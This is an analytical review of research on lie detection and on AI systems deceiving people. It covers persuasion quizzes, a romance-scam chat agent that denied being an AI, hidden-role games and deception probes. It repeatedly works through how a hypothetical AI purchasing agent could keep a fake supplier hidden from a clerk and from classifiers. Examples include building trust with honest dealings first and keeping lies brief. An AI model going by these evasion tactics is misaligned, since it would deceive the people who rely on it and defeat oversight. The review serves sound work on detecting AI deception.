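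The survey by Sánchez and her co-authors suggested that ordinary people also rely on facts when they discover lies. In an earlier study that Bond and DePaulo cite, most discoveries involved physical evidence or other people, and discovery could take days, weeks or months. Judges in standard experiments have to decide at once and can't gather information, so the 54% figure is weak evidence of how often people eventually learn the truth.

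### How good a cue consistency is

An auditor can also question two people separately and compare their answers. Suppose two managers claim to have inspected the warehouse together, and she asks each of them the same five unexpected questions, each with four plausible answers. If they invented the visit and have to guess, they will agree on about one answer. If they did go, and each remembers four of the five details correctly, they will agree on about three of the five.

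The result can reverse when the managers expected the questions. Two liars who rehearsed together can agree on all five answers, while the honest pair, who saw no need to prepare, still agree on about three. An auditor who treated full agreement as proof of honesty would then clear the liars and suspect the honest managers.

The same problem arises when one person tells a story twice, because honest people forget things, correct themselves and remember new details, while a liar can memorize a script. Experiments that varied how much time speakers had to prepare offer slight support for this. In Bond and DePaulo's analysis, judges were slightly worse at telling lies from truths when speakers had prepared, and prepared messages seemed more truthful to them.

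Listeners seem to treat consistency as a sign of truth. In four experiments on why people tend to believe speakers, *The Source of the Truth Bias* found no link between this tendency and how much time people had to think. The last experiment suggested instead that the tendency reflects whether a statement seems internally consistent. If that is right, rehearsing helps a liar both by removing contradictions that might expose him and by making his story more believable.

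Checking for consistency is therefore most useful on points that the liar could not have prepared. A contradiction is still worth a follow-up question, but a consistent account is only weak evidence that someone is telling the truth.

### Classifiers trained on human lies

Researchers have also trained computer programs, called classifiers, to separate written lies from written truths. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this work and combined the results of 3,653 classifiers, which had an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). Pfründer and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that trained programs outperform human judges.

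A classifier that was right 74.4% of the time about both lies and truths would still be a poor basis for accusations. Among 1,000 requests with ten lies, it would flag about seven lies and 253 honest requests. That is fewer false alarms than the human judge's 386, but a firm would need another way to tell which of the 260 flagged requests were false.

Newer technology has made little difference. Large language models, which researchers mostly used without training them for the task, did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical models. Other language models that were trained for the task did 3.5 points better. Because manual methods, such as carefully coding statements, also reach about 70%, Loconte and colleagues suggest that detection from words alone has a ceiling of 70 to 75%.

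The ceiling may partly reflect poor data. Only 12% of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify, and a quarter relied on inferred labels, such as a court's verdict or other people's impressions. If a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, a classifier that was really right 80% of the time would appear to score 74%:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Other flaws push the scores up. About a quarter of the reports used a set of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A classifier could do well on these by learning to tell TripAdvisor users from paid workers. Researchers tested only 24% of the models on independent data, where accuracy was about five points lower. So 74.4% is a reasonable estimate of performance in this research, but a firm should expect lower accuracy from a classifier that was not trained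 on its employees' messages.

### How much worse AI could make things

If an AI system gave judges no useful cues, the accuracy of their passive judgements would fall only from 54% to 50%, which researchers call a floor effect.

The floor effect also makes a difference in accuracy hard to measure. An experiment needs about 2,400 independent judgements of human statements and as many of AI statements to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 54% accuracy with humans to 50% with AI, at the usual 5% significance level. The typical study in Bond and DePaulo's collection had about 650 judgements in all. With an interview method that is 71% accurate for humans, about 80 judgements of each kind would be enough to detect a fall to chance.

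However, accuracy can fall below 50% if lies contain misleading signs of honesty. Kleinberg and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI language model, rewrite the invented stories from their experiment to appear truthful. Readers who judged without guidance then rated the invented stories as slightly more truthful than the real ones, with an effect size of −0.25. In a second experiment, the researchers told the newer model GPT-4o that readers would judge by detail, and its rewriting reduced those readers' accuracy to chance. When it rewrote the stories to fool a classifier instead, readers who judged by detail still did better than chance. This shows that a language model can defeat the detail method when told that readers are using it. Because the original liars were human, the evidence is about people who use AI to lie, not about AI systems that conceal their own actions.

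Overall accuracy can also stay the same while people miss more lies. If people trusted an AI system more than they trust a person, they might recognize 81% of its truths and only 27% of its lies. Their accuracy would still be 54%, but they would miss 73% of the lies instead of 53%. Any comparison between AI and human liars therefore needs separate figures for truths and lies.

Accuracy can fall substantially only where people now do well against human liars, as they can with unexpected questions or held-back evidence. Unexpected questions work because people find it hard to invent answers, which may not be true of an AI system. The photograph of the car park works instead because the liar neither made it nor knew that the auditor had it.

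## Experiments that compare AI and human deceivers directly

A direct comparison gives an AI system and a person the same deceptive task and measures how well each does. In two recent experiments with people as the targets, the AI system misled them more often than the human deceivers did. However, the targets had no records to check, and the human deceivers were amateurs. Two other experiments used a machine as the judge and had mixed results.

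### Trust in true and false advice

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Ten questions, each with two possible answers, went to 888 of them, and the other 354 acted as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted live about each question with either a human persuader or Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice might not help.

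Participants followed deceptive advice 45.7% of the time when it came from Claude and 35.4% of the time when it came from a person, a difference of 10.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 14.8).

Both figures overstate the effect of the lies, because people who worked alone also chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. People answered 70.2% of the questions correctly alone, 62.4% when a human persuader was lying to them and 55.1% when Claude was, so Claude's lies lowered accuracy by about twice as much.

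Claude was more persuasive when it was honest, too. People followed its true advice 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for human persuaders. So they may have trusted Claude more in general, without being much worse at telling its lies from its truths. Psychologists separate these two possibilities with a measure of discrimination called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(*T*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *T* is the share of true advice people followed, *F* is the share of false advice they followed, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher *d*′ means people were better at telling true advice from false. The averages give a *d*′ of 1.42 for human persuaders and 1.31 for Claude, a small difference.

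If people had distinguished true from false advice as well with Claude as with humans, but had still followed 88.6% of Claude's true advice, they would have followed 41.6% of its false advice. On this estimate, about six points of the ten-point gap come from greater trust in Claude and about four from people being worse at telling its true advice from its false advice. This split is rough because it relies on group averages and because people used their own knowledge as well as the persuader's words. Still, it suggests that a warning might remove much of the gap but also make people doubt the system's honest messages.

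The extra trust may come partly from style. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more absolute words such as "completely" and "definitely". Liu and colleagues estimate that these words account for about 1.5 points of Claude's overall lead of 7.6 points. Message length had no clear separate effect when they analyzed several features together.

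In a follow-up experiment, people followed deceptive advice from another model, DeepSeek v3, 34.7% of the time. Participants in the first experiment had followed deceptive advice from human persuaders 28.2% of the time on the same types of question. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments.

### Deception over many questions and days

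Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. Counting true and false advice together, it started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question. Most of the decline was in false advice. People became 1.6 points less likely to follow Claude's false advice with each question, while their response to false advice from humans hardly changed. If Claude's lead on false advice averaged 10.3 points and shrank at a constant rate, it fell from about 17 points on the first question to about 3 on the tenth.

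One likely reason is that people noticed when Claude was wrong. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where a quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. People followed 72.6% of Claude's advice before such an experience and 60.5% afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader barely changed the rate, from 60.0% to 59.1%. So people who noticed Claude was wrong came to trust it about as much as they trusted a person. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They also found that Claude's phrasing was more repetitive, which may have put people off.

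An AI purchasing agent that hides a false supplier for a year has to deal with the same clerk repeatedly. If she trusts the agent less each time she recognizes a falsehood, a long deception will be harder than a short one, and the agent could lose an advantage it would have in a ten-minute experiment.

But the quiz made it unusually easy to learn to distrust the advice, because about half of it was false and people already knew many of the answers. Suppose the clerk recognizes one false statement in five. After five lies, the number in a typical quiz, she has a 67% chance of having recognized at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). If the agent lies to her only twice in a year, her chance is 36%, and lower still if the lies concern a bank's rules she doesn't know. People's willingness to follow Claude's true advice did not fall significantly during the quiz. An agent that tells the truth nearly all the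 time might therefore keep the clerk's trust for as long as it needs to.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend people online over weeks or months and then steer them into fake investments. For a week, 22 participants spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners. They believed both partners were human, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent waited before replying, made small typing errors, kept summaries of earlier chats and claimed to be ill on the fourth day to win sympathy.

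On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI partner succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partner with 18%. Participants also reported more trust in the AI partner. Its lies were mostly about itself, such as its job and family, and participants, unlike the quiz takers, couldn't check them against what they already knew.

The agent made mistakes that might have exposed it. It forgot one participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but people accepted simple excuses, such as being forgetful that day. One participant suspected the agent was an AI because its replies were so caring, and asked if it was. The agent answered that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it.

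Afterwards, the researchers told participants that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly, where guessing would give about 11. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight bias, saying that people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. But hindsight can't be the whole explanation, because participants had to choose before the researchers revealed which partner it was. The chats must have contained usable clues, but participants had no reason to look for them until someone raised the possibility of an AI, which fits Levine's truth-default theory. The researchers' wording may also have helped, since it described an AI "designed to build trust" and one partner had been much more attentive. The result shows that participants could identify the AI once they knew there was one, but not that they could have worked out what it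 was meant to get from them.

The difference between 46% and 18% is uncertain because the sample had only 22 people, of whom about ten complied with the AI and four with the human. Everyone dealt with both partners, so the appropriate test uses only the people who complied with one and refused the other. If the four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, the exact *p*-value is 0.03. If none of them did, it is 0.18, which many researchers would treat as compatible with chance. The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, and some people may have found the productivity app more useful.

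The number of human partners matters as well, and Gressel and colleagues do not report it. If only a few people played this part, one dull correspondent could lower the human score for many participants at once. Statisticians estimate how much information such a sample really contains with this formula:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of participants, *m* is the number who share each human partner, and ρ measures how similar one partner's results are across conversations. If two people each talked with 11 participants and ρ were 0.1, the 22 conversations would provide only as much information about human deceivers in general as 11 independent ones.

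### How skilled the human deceivers were

In both experiments, AI systems outdid ordinary people, but a harder test would compare them with skilled deceivers. The human persuaders in the quiz were online participants who wrote about 14 words per question. They had a financial incentive to try, but that did not make them practiced persuaders. A con artist might have written more, or asked the quiz taker what made her unsure.

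The human partners in the week-long experiment had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary work at a university. Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, which suggests that it was better company. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and far stronger motives, since many are trafficking victims who face violence if they miss their targets.

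The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them low-level scammers. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, and senior specialists then took over to get the money. None of the interviewees described an operation that had automated the whole scam, so scammers with a lot of money at stake still chose skilled humans for the decisive deception.

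That choice is only modest evidence that skilled humans are better at it, because the specialists also run fake investment sites and launder money, and insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI models. In any case, human fraudsters already use AI. All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, for tasks such as translating messages and drafting replies. An experiment that compares an AI system with an unaided person may soon apply to few professional fraudsters.

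The experiments didn't test the strongest AI models of late 2026 either. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4o, which all date from 2024 and are far less capable. The results can't show how much more convincing the newer models are when they lie.

### When a machine is the judge

Pfründer and colleagues had people and a language model try to fool a classifier that was trained on true and invented personal stories and was right 78% of the time. Each attacker received a story that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, and rewrote it up to ten times to reverse the label. The attackers saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt. The people were online participants paid by the hour, and the model was Meta's Llama 3.3.

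| Task | Llama 3.3 succeeded | Humans succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story seem true | 90.6% | 52.7% |
| Make a true story seem invented | 4.2% | 52.2% |

Llama was much better than people at making stories seem true, which is usually a deceiver's goal. It also needed fewer attempts to reach its best result, 2.4 on average compared with 4.2 for people. But it failed at making stories seem false, which suggests that it had little ability to predict what the classifier would label a lie. To make a story seem true, people added sensory and contextual detail and used fewer words about thinking, and they did the reverse to make it seem false. Llama added detail and removed words about thinking for both goals.

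In a further test, the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase the stories without mentioning deception. A single paraphrase made 35.4% of the invented stories seem true to the classifier, compared with 53.8% for Llama's first deliberate attempt. About two-thirds of its success on a first attempt may therefore come from its normal way of writing. Part of the 35.4% may reflect the choice of stories, because the classifier had been unusually confident about all of them and almost any change was likely to lower its confidence. An AI agent that writes to a clerk in this style, or a dishonest employee who has a model polish his email, could get past such a classifier without trying to.

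The attacks weakened the classifier but did not make it useless. Its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.77 after Llama's rewriting and to 0.59 after people's. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen true story as more truthful than a randomly chosen invented one. Llama's rewriting pushed most invented stories past the threshold for "true", but they still tended to score lower than the true stories, so a firm could recover some of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold. People lowered the AUC further because they also made true stories look false, which someone hiding a fraud seldom needs to do.

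These results don't show how readers would have reacted, since no human judged whether the stories were true. People wrote the original lies, and Llama only had to reword them. The test also favored Llama by allowing it ten attempts with a score after each. For an agent that can't consult the firm's classifier, the 53.8% that Llama managed on its first attempt is a better estimate than 90.6%.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used a machine judge to identify deceivers in group conversations from the game Mafia. A few players secretly belong to the mafia, and the others are bystanders. Everyone talks and votes to eliminate a player each day, and the mafia eliminate a bystander each night. The researchers ran 35 games among agents built on GPT-4o and took 28 human games from an earlier study. They removed the passages that revealed eliminated players' roles, then asked another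 OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, to name two mafia members from each transcript.

It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of the AI transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. The researchers conclude that language models hide better than people. But guessing also does fairly well at this task, and it does slightly better in the human games, which had fewer players on average. With ten players, two of them mafia, the chance that two random guesses include at least one mafia member is:

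1 − (8/10 × 7/9) = 0.378

The researchers estimate the chance rate at 37.8% for the AI games and 40.3% for the human ones. GPT-4-Turbo therefore beat chance by 14.5 points on AI transcripts and 18.3 points on human ones. Adjusting for chance reduces the gap in its accuracy between the two from 6.3 points to 3.8.

Even the larger gap could easily be due to chance. The averages combine 111 AI transcripts and 87 human ones. If all the transcripts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, more than the difference itself. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the transcripts overlap, being the same games cut off after different days.

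| Transcript covers | AI games: found at least one | Human games: found at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Days 1 to 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Days 1 to 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Days 1 to 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |

The AI players' advantage is largest on the first day, when GPT-4-Turbo did worse than guessing on their transcripts. By the fourth day, the AI mafia are easier to find than the human mafia, but the figures for that day are 7 of 9 AI games and 5 of 8 human ones, so a different result in one game would move either figure by more than ten points. That is too little data to link the reversal to Claude's fading advantage in the quiz.

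The conversations also differed greatly in length. An average AI game had 269 messages of about 110 words each, or roughly 29,500 words. An average human game had 73 messages of about six words each, or roughly 430 words. The extra text in the AI games could have given GPT-4-Turbo more clues or made the useful ones harder to find. Kao and colleagues argue that the length did not hurt detection, because accuracy rose as the transcripts grew. But each additional day in the game also added votes and eliminations, which could raise accuracy even if the extra talk made the task harder.

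The design leaves another explanation open. The AI mafia hid among AI bystanders, and the human mafia hid among human bystanders. If the AI bystanders behaved suspiciously, the AI mafia would blend in without being good liars. To separate these explanations, both kinds of mafia would have to hide among the same bystanders. Kao and colleagues cite an earlier study that put people and AI agents into the same games, but it compared how often each side won, and the players had to speak in turn.

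### Signs of deception in AI speech

The first argument would be stronger if AI deceivers gave nothing away in their language. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for verbal signs of deception in 150 games of Werewolf, a game similar to Mafia, which 12 language models played in Chinese. They compared 1,394 statements by ordinary wolves, the hidden enemies, with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. They left out players with special roles because those roles change what a player has to talk about.

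Wolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and more expressing uncertainty. The clearest of the 12 word-based differences was in emotional emphasis, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.145, which means a random wolf statement would score higher than a random villager statement about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Almost the whole effect came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as when a wolf called two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", so a wolf could avoid this sign by dropping the word.

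Human readers found broader differences. Three annotators who did not know the players' roles rated 392 statements from 0 to 3 on several kinds of behaviour. The largest difference was in defensive over-explanation, on which wolves scored 0.42 points higher after adjustment for message length and the speaking model. Wolves also did more to present themselves as fair and reliable. The annotators did not have to say who was a wolf, so their ratings don't measure how often people would have caught one.

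The researchers gave that task to five language models, which judged single statements after seeing two examples from each side. The models were right 60.8 to 70.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The judges were machines with labelled examples, and they were identifying a role. A wolf may tell the truth, and Cui and colleagues did not check which statements were false. The higher scores therefore don't show that AI lies are easier to detect than human lies, on which people average 54%.

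Deception may be easier to detect with more statements from the same speaker. A score for emotional emphasis had an AUC of 0.56 on each player's first statement and 0.64 on the first three. Some of that rise may reflect which players survived long enough to speak three times. If the rise is real, readers have more evidence to judge an AI system by when it has to keep talking, as the fading of Claude's lead in the quiz also suggests.

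*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined AI agents in a text version of the game *Among Us*. Because no human players took part, its results don't show whether AI deceivers give away more or less than people do. The paper leaves games with both human and AI players to future work.

### What the judges could check

The two arguments disagree most about evidence-based checks, and these experiments barely tested such checks. Quiz takers could have looked up many of the answers, but the researchers excluded anyone who searched the web. In the week-long experiment, a video call might have exposed the AI partner within seconds, but the rules allowed only text. Both rules made sense for measuring persuasion and trust, but they removed the kind of check that works best against human liars. The judge in the Mafia games came closest to having evidence, since it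 saw votes that no player could fake.

The results therefore support a narrower claim than the first argument makes. When people can judge only from a conversation, an AI system from 2024 or 2025 can mislead them more often than an untrained or lightly trained person can. The quiz is the best evidence because it had hundreds of participants, random assignment and separate figures for truths and lies. It can't show a difference in kind, since each quiz taker decided alone.

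| Study | Who deceived | Who judged | What the researchers measured | Could the judge check records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; 354 paid human persuaders | Quiz takers | How often people followed deceptive advice: AI 45.7%, humans 35.4% | No, the rules banned web searches |
| Gressel and colleagues | An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o; an unreported number of trained university staff | 22 chat partners | How often people installed an app on request: AI 46%, humans 18% | No, text chat only |
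| Pfründer and colleagues | Llama 3.3; paid online participants, both rewriting human stories | A trained classifier | How often a rewritten lie passed as true: AI 90.6%, humans 52.7% | No, it saw only the story |
| Kao and colleagues | GPT-4o agents; human players from an earlier study | GPT-4-Turbo | How often the judge found at least one mafia member: AI games 52.3%, human games 58.6% | Partly, it saw votes but not roles |
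| Cui and colleagues | 12 language models; no humans | Five language models | How often the judge identified a speaker's side: 60.8 to 70.2%, no human figure | No, it saw single statements |

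## Evidence on consistency, tailoring and scale

Claude misled quiz takers more often than people did, which could have several causes. An AI system might contradict itself less than a human liar, choose a better story for each listener, or produce more text. Researchers have some measurements related to each possibility, but they have seldom had people tell the same lies for comparison.

### Keeping a false account straight

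*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), by Pacchiardi and colleagues, proposed an early method for catching a lying model, which was to ask it unrelated questions after a suspected lie rather than look for contradictions. Other researchers have since looked inside models for patterns of activity that separate true statements from false ones. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) examines whether such patterns carry over from one kind of conversation to another. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites a newer paper by Natarajan and colleagues, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, whose title suggests that a single detector of this kind misses some deception. These detectors require access to a model's internal activity, which a clerk doesn't have, though she can still ask the model another question about the bank.

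In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently five models from 2024 could deceive. They told each model to give false answers to questions on trivia, translation and mathematics and to keep up the deception. After a false answer, the model had to write about something else and then answer a follow-up question about the original point.

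OpenAI's o1 lied again in response to 91% of follow-up questions, and 75% of those second lies agreed with the first. So it consistently maintained about 69% of its lies when questioned again. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 lied readily at first, but they lied again only 7 to 8% of the time and consistently maintained at most 5% of their lies. Someone who asked either model twice would usually have received two different answers.

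Even o1 would maintain only about 16% of its lies through five follow-up questions (0.69⁵) if each question carried the same independent risk. However, Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models struggled because they had to combine the instruction to lie with what they had already said. Newer models reason better, so an agent in late 2026 could probably do better than these figures. The purchasing agent's lie is also easier to defend than a wrong sum, because the clerk doesn't know the bank's rules.

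Models can also contradict themselves when nobody has told them to lie. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives an example in which researchers asked Qwen3 a complicated question but left out a link it needed to answer. Qwen3 invented the link without saying so. When the researchers asked a simpler question about the same gap, it reasoned correctly without the link. The invention may have been closer to hallucination than to concealment, but the follow-up question still exposed it.

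In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) questioned models for longer. They followed up on details, confronted the models with outside facts and repeated questions, a method taken from a declassified CIA report on Hungarian secret police interrogations. They asked 50 questions of each of 80 AI personas (language models playing a person with a set age, job and family), then repeated the opening questions. They also questioned 63 people about their own lives. None of the eight groups of personas matched the people's overall score. In the paper's illustration, a persona gives its birth year once as 1983 and once as 1967.

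This is weaker evidence against AI consistency than it looks, because the people were telling the truth and had nothing to invent. The score also penalizes evasion. If *c* is the share of questions that a persona properly answers and *n* is the share of its answers that contradict nothing earlier, its internal consistency score is:

2*cn* / (*c* + *n*)

A persona that answers 60% of the questions and never contradicts itself scores 0.75, the same as one that answers 75% and contradicts itself in a quarter of its answers, even though an interrogator would catch the second far more easily.

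A bluff can sometimes expose a lie, as patient questioning can. In a game transcript from *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026), a detective with no GPS evidence tells a model-played suspect that the police can track another man's GPS. The suspect immediately confesses and admits that it invented the man. But a model that believes whatever an interrogator tells it might also confess to things it hadn't done, so its confession would be weak evidence of guilt.

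### Long relationships and separate copies

The clerk deals with the agent for months, so asking a few questions in one sitting is only part of the test. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a series of 14 linked consulting tasks, in which later plans had to build on earlier estimates. A second model supervised the work, and a third audited the record for deception. The auditor flagged 21% of interactions with Claude Sonnet 4 and 79% with one DeepSeek model. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its documents properly. Gemini claimed to have absorbed the rule but kept citing the documents incorrectly.

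The supervisor ended up with less trust in models that deceived more often, possibly because a long deception is hard to sustain. But a weak model may both do poor work and invent results to cover for it, so the supervisor may have reacted only to the poor work. The auditor found just 7.1% more cases of deception when it could read the whole record than when it read only the step after each planned disruption, such as a loss of survey data. The comparison did not test human readers.

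In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play 188 games of Avalon, in which a hidden minority tries to sabotage the group's missions. The agents remembered earlier games. To gain trust, the saboteurs let early missions succeed in nine of 12 games (75%) where the agents had more time to reason, and in 27 of 76 comparable games (36%) where they had little time. An AI purchasing agent could use the same strategy by handling real suppliers honestly before inventing a fake one.

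However, this patience doesn't show that the agents can keep a lie consistent from one game to the next, because all the players learned one another's roles after each game and then received new ones. Memory also helped the listeners. Although players with good reputations received 46% more places on later teams, some agents warned that trusting players for their past behaviour could be a trap. Human players also use early cooperation as a strategy, but no humans took part in the study, so it can't show whether humans or AI agents are better at it.

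Separate copies of a model may also contradict each other, because one copy may not know what another has said. In an example from *PRISON* (2025), a model playing a police officer questions two suspects, also played by models, who share an alibi. One makes a slip, and the other plans to steer the officer back to the alibi. It can do this because the two are questioned together and it heard the slip. A real investigator would question them separately.

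None of these researchers asked human liars the same questions or tested whether copies of a model in separate sessions could consistently tell the same story. The claim that AI systems contradict themselves less than skilled human liars is untested. The evidence shows only that some models can maintain a simple lie through one follow-up question.

### Fitting the message to the person

Experiments on tailoring usually give a model some facts about a person and test whether the model then persuades that person better. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that messages from ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile, based on seven small studies with 1,788 participants in all.

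Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested tailoring in live debates. They had 900 people argue about social and political questions against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of moving participants towards its side than a human opponent without it. When neither had the information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The information gave human debaters no measurable benefit.

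The relevant comparison for measuring the effect of tailoring is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The ratio of the two results is 1.812 / 1.219, or 1.49, so the facts raised the odds by about 49%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% fall to a 128% rise, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported the difference as statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.04. In September 2026, they changed the *p*-value to 0.07 in *Author Correction* (2026) and wrote that the comparison does not establish an advantage from personalization.

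A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that tailoring had a small effect. In the study, 19 models talked to 76,977 people in the UK about political issues. It tested three ways of using personal data, which ranged from including a person's stated opinion in the model's instructions to training models on personal details. On average, tailoring moved opinions by another 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over only telling it to be persuasive. Each extra factual claim was associated with a rise of about 0.30 points, so the average effect of tailoring was about the same as the rise associated with one or two more claims.

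The two studies' results may differ because of message length. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't win by supplying many facts. Choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one. If so, tailoring could help the purchasing agent more than the larger study suggests, since a request to a clerk is short. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

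Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals for donations beat generic ones in one study but not in the other, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that personal data can only widen a persuader's options, so researchers should ask how much the data help and in what form. This is true only if the data are accurate. For example, an agent that tailored its excuses to the clerk using messages from the clerk's predecessor might do better with a plain request.

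None of these experiments measures all tailoring, because a model without a profile can still respond to what a person writes. In the larger study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. That gain may come partly from fitting replies to objections and partly from having more time to present facts.

### Whether tailoring explains AI's lead over experts

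Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. They compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions on UK policy 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers.

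The researchers then coached the debaters on the AI that had beaten them, but a gap of 4.1 points remained. When they also limited the AI to the debaters' typical message length and writing speed, the gap disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). These limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the experiments, being an AI had no reliable additional effect after accounting for the number of claims.

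The limited model could still adapt its replies to each person, yet it did no better than a coached debater. The AI's lead also appeared in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, which is consistent with a general strength. Tailoring therefore explains little of the result, though it may explain some, since shorter messages also leave less room for tailoring.

Persuasion studies test whether people notice falsehoods in conversation, which is one part of detecting a cover story. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied (*r* = 0.05). This applies to human persuaders as well as AI ones. However, participants judged passively, without checking the claims.

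But unlike a persuader, who wants attention, someone with a cover story usually wants the conversation to end. Making many claims helps an AI system persuade, but it could expose the system when it is hiding something. Suppose a listener has a 2% chance of recognizing any given false claim as false. She then has a 22% chance of recognizing at least one of 12 false claims, and a 53% chance with 37. The purchasing agent would do better with a single dull sentence about the bank, where its measured advantage in persuasion would not help it.

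The experiments also tested a different kind of tailoring from the one the agent needs. The agent has to know which excuse the clerk can't refute, and her age or political party won't reveal that. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments varied with what participants knew about the topic, which suggests that experiments should test the role of knowledge. Personal data can make AI messages slightly more persuasive, but the tailoring experiments did not measure whether such data makes a cover story harder to detect.

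### Cost and volume

The figures on speed are clearer. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI models produced 294 words in under a second, at least 500 times as fast per word. The first two experiments needed 275 human persuaders to hold about 4,200 conversations, or about 15 each. Participants assigned to a human persuader were also less likely to get a conversation, because a persuader had to be free.

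People were also expensive. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which costs £7 at the debaters' base rate of £30 an hour. Their average bonus of £8.50 brings the total to £15.50, before any pay for preparation. At the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, the same time costs about £33.

A fair comparison should count successes as well as conversations. Among people who at first opposed the view that the persuader was defending, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Even at 34%, the debaters' pay would be about £46 for each person who changed sides. An AI conversation took roughly 1,900 words of output. If generating them cost 10 pence, an assumed figure, each person who changed sides would cost about 21 pence. (Some people in both groups might have changed their minds anyway.)

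These savings allow more attempts but don't make any single attempt harder to detect. When the researchers removed the AI's advantage in speed and length, it was only as persuasive as a coached expert. A firm facing such a system would have to deal with many more skilled attempts, though each might be no better than a good human's.

Jones and Bergen describe two ways that volume could make each attempt more likely to succeed. People sometimes find a claim more believable just because they have encountered it before, so repetition could help a false story. A system that makes thousands of attempts could also learn which excuses work. However, quiz takers trusted Claude less as the questions went on, and a clerk who receives the same excuse every week may start to doubt it.

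The first argument assumes that matching paperwork is cheap to produce, as well as conversation. The purchasing agent needs both, and the figures on persuasion don't measure how many sets of forged documents would survive an audit, or what a human forger would charge for the same quality.

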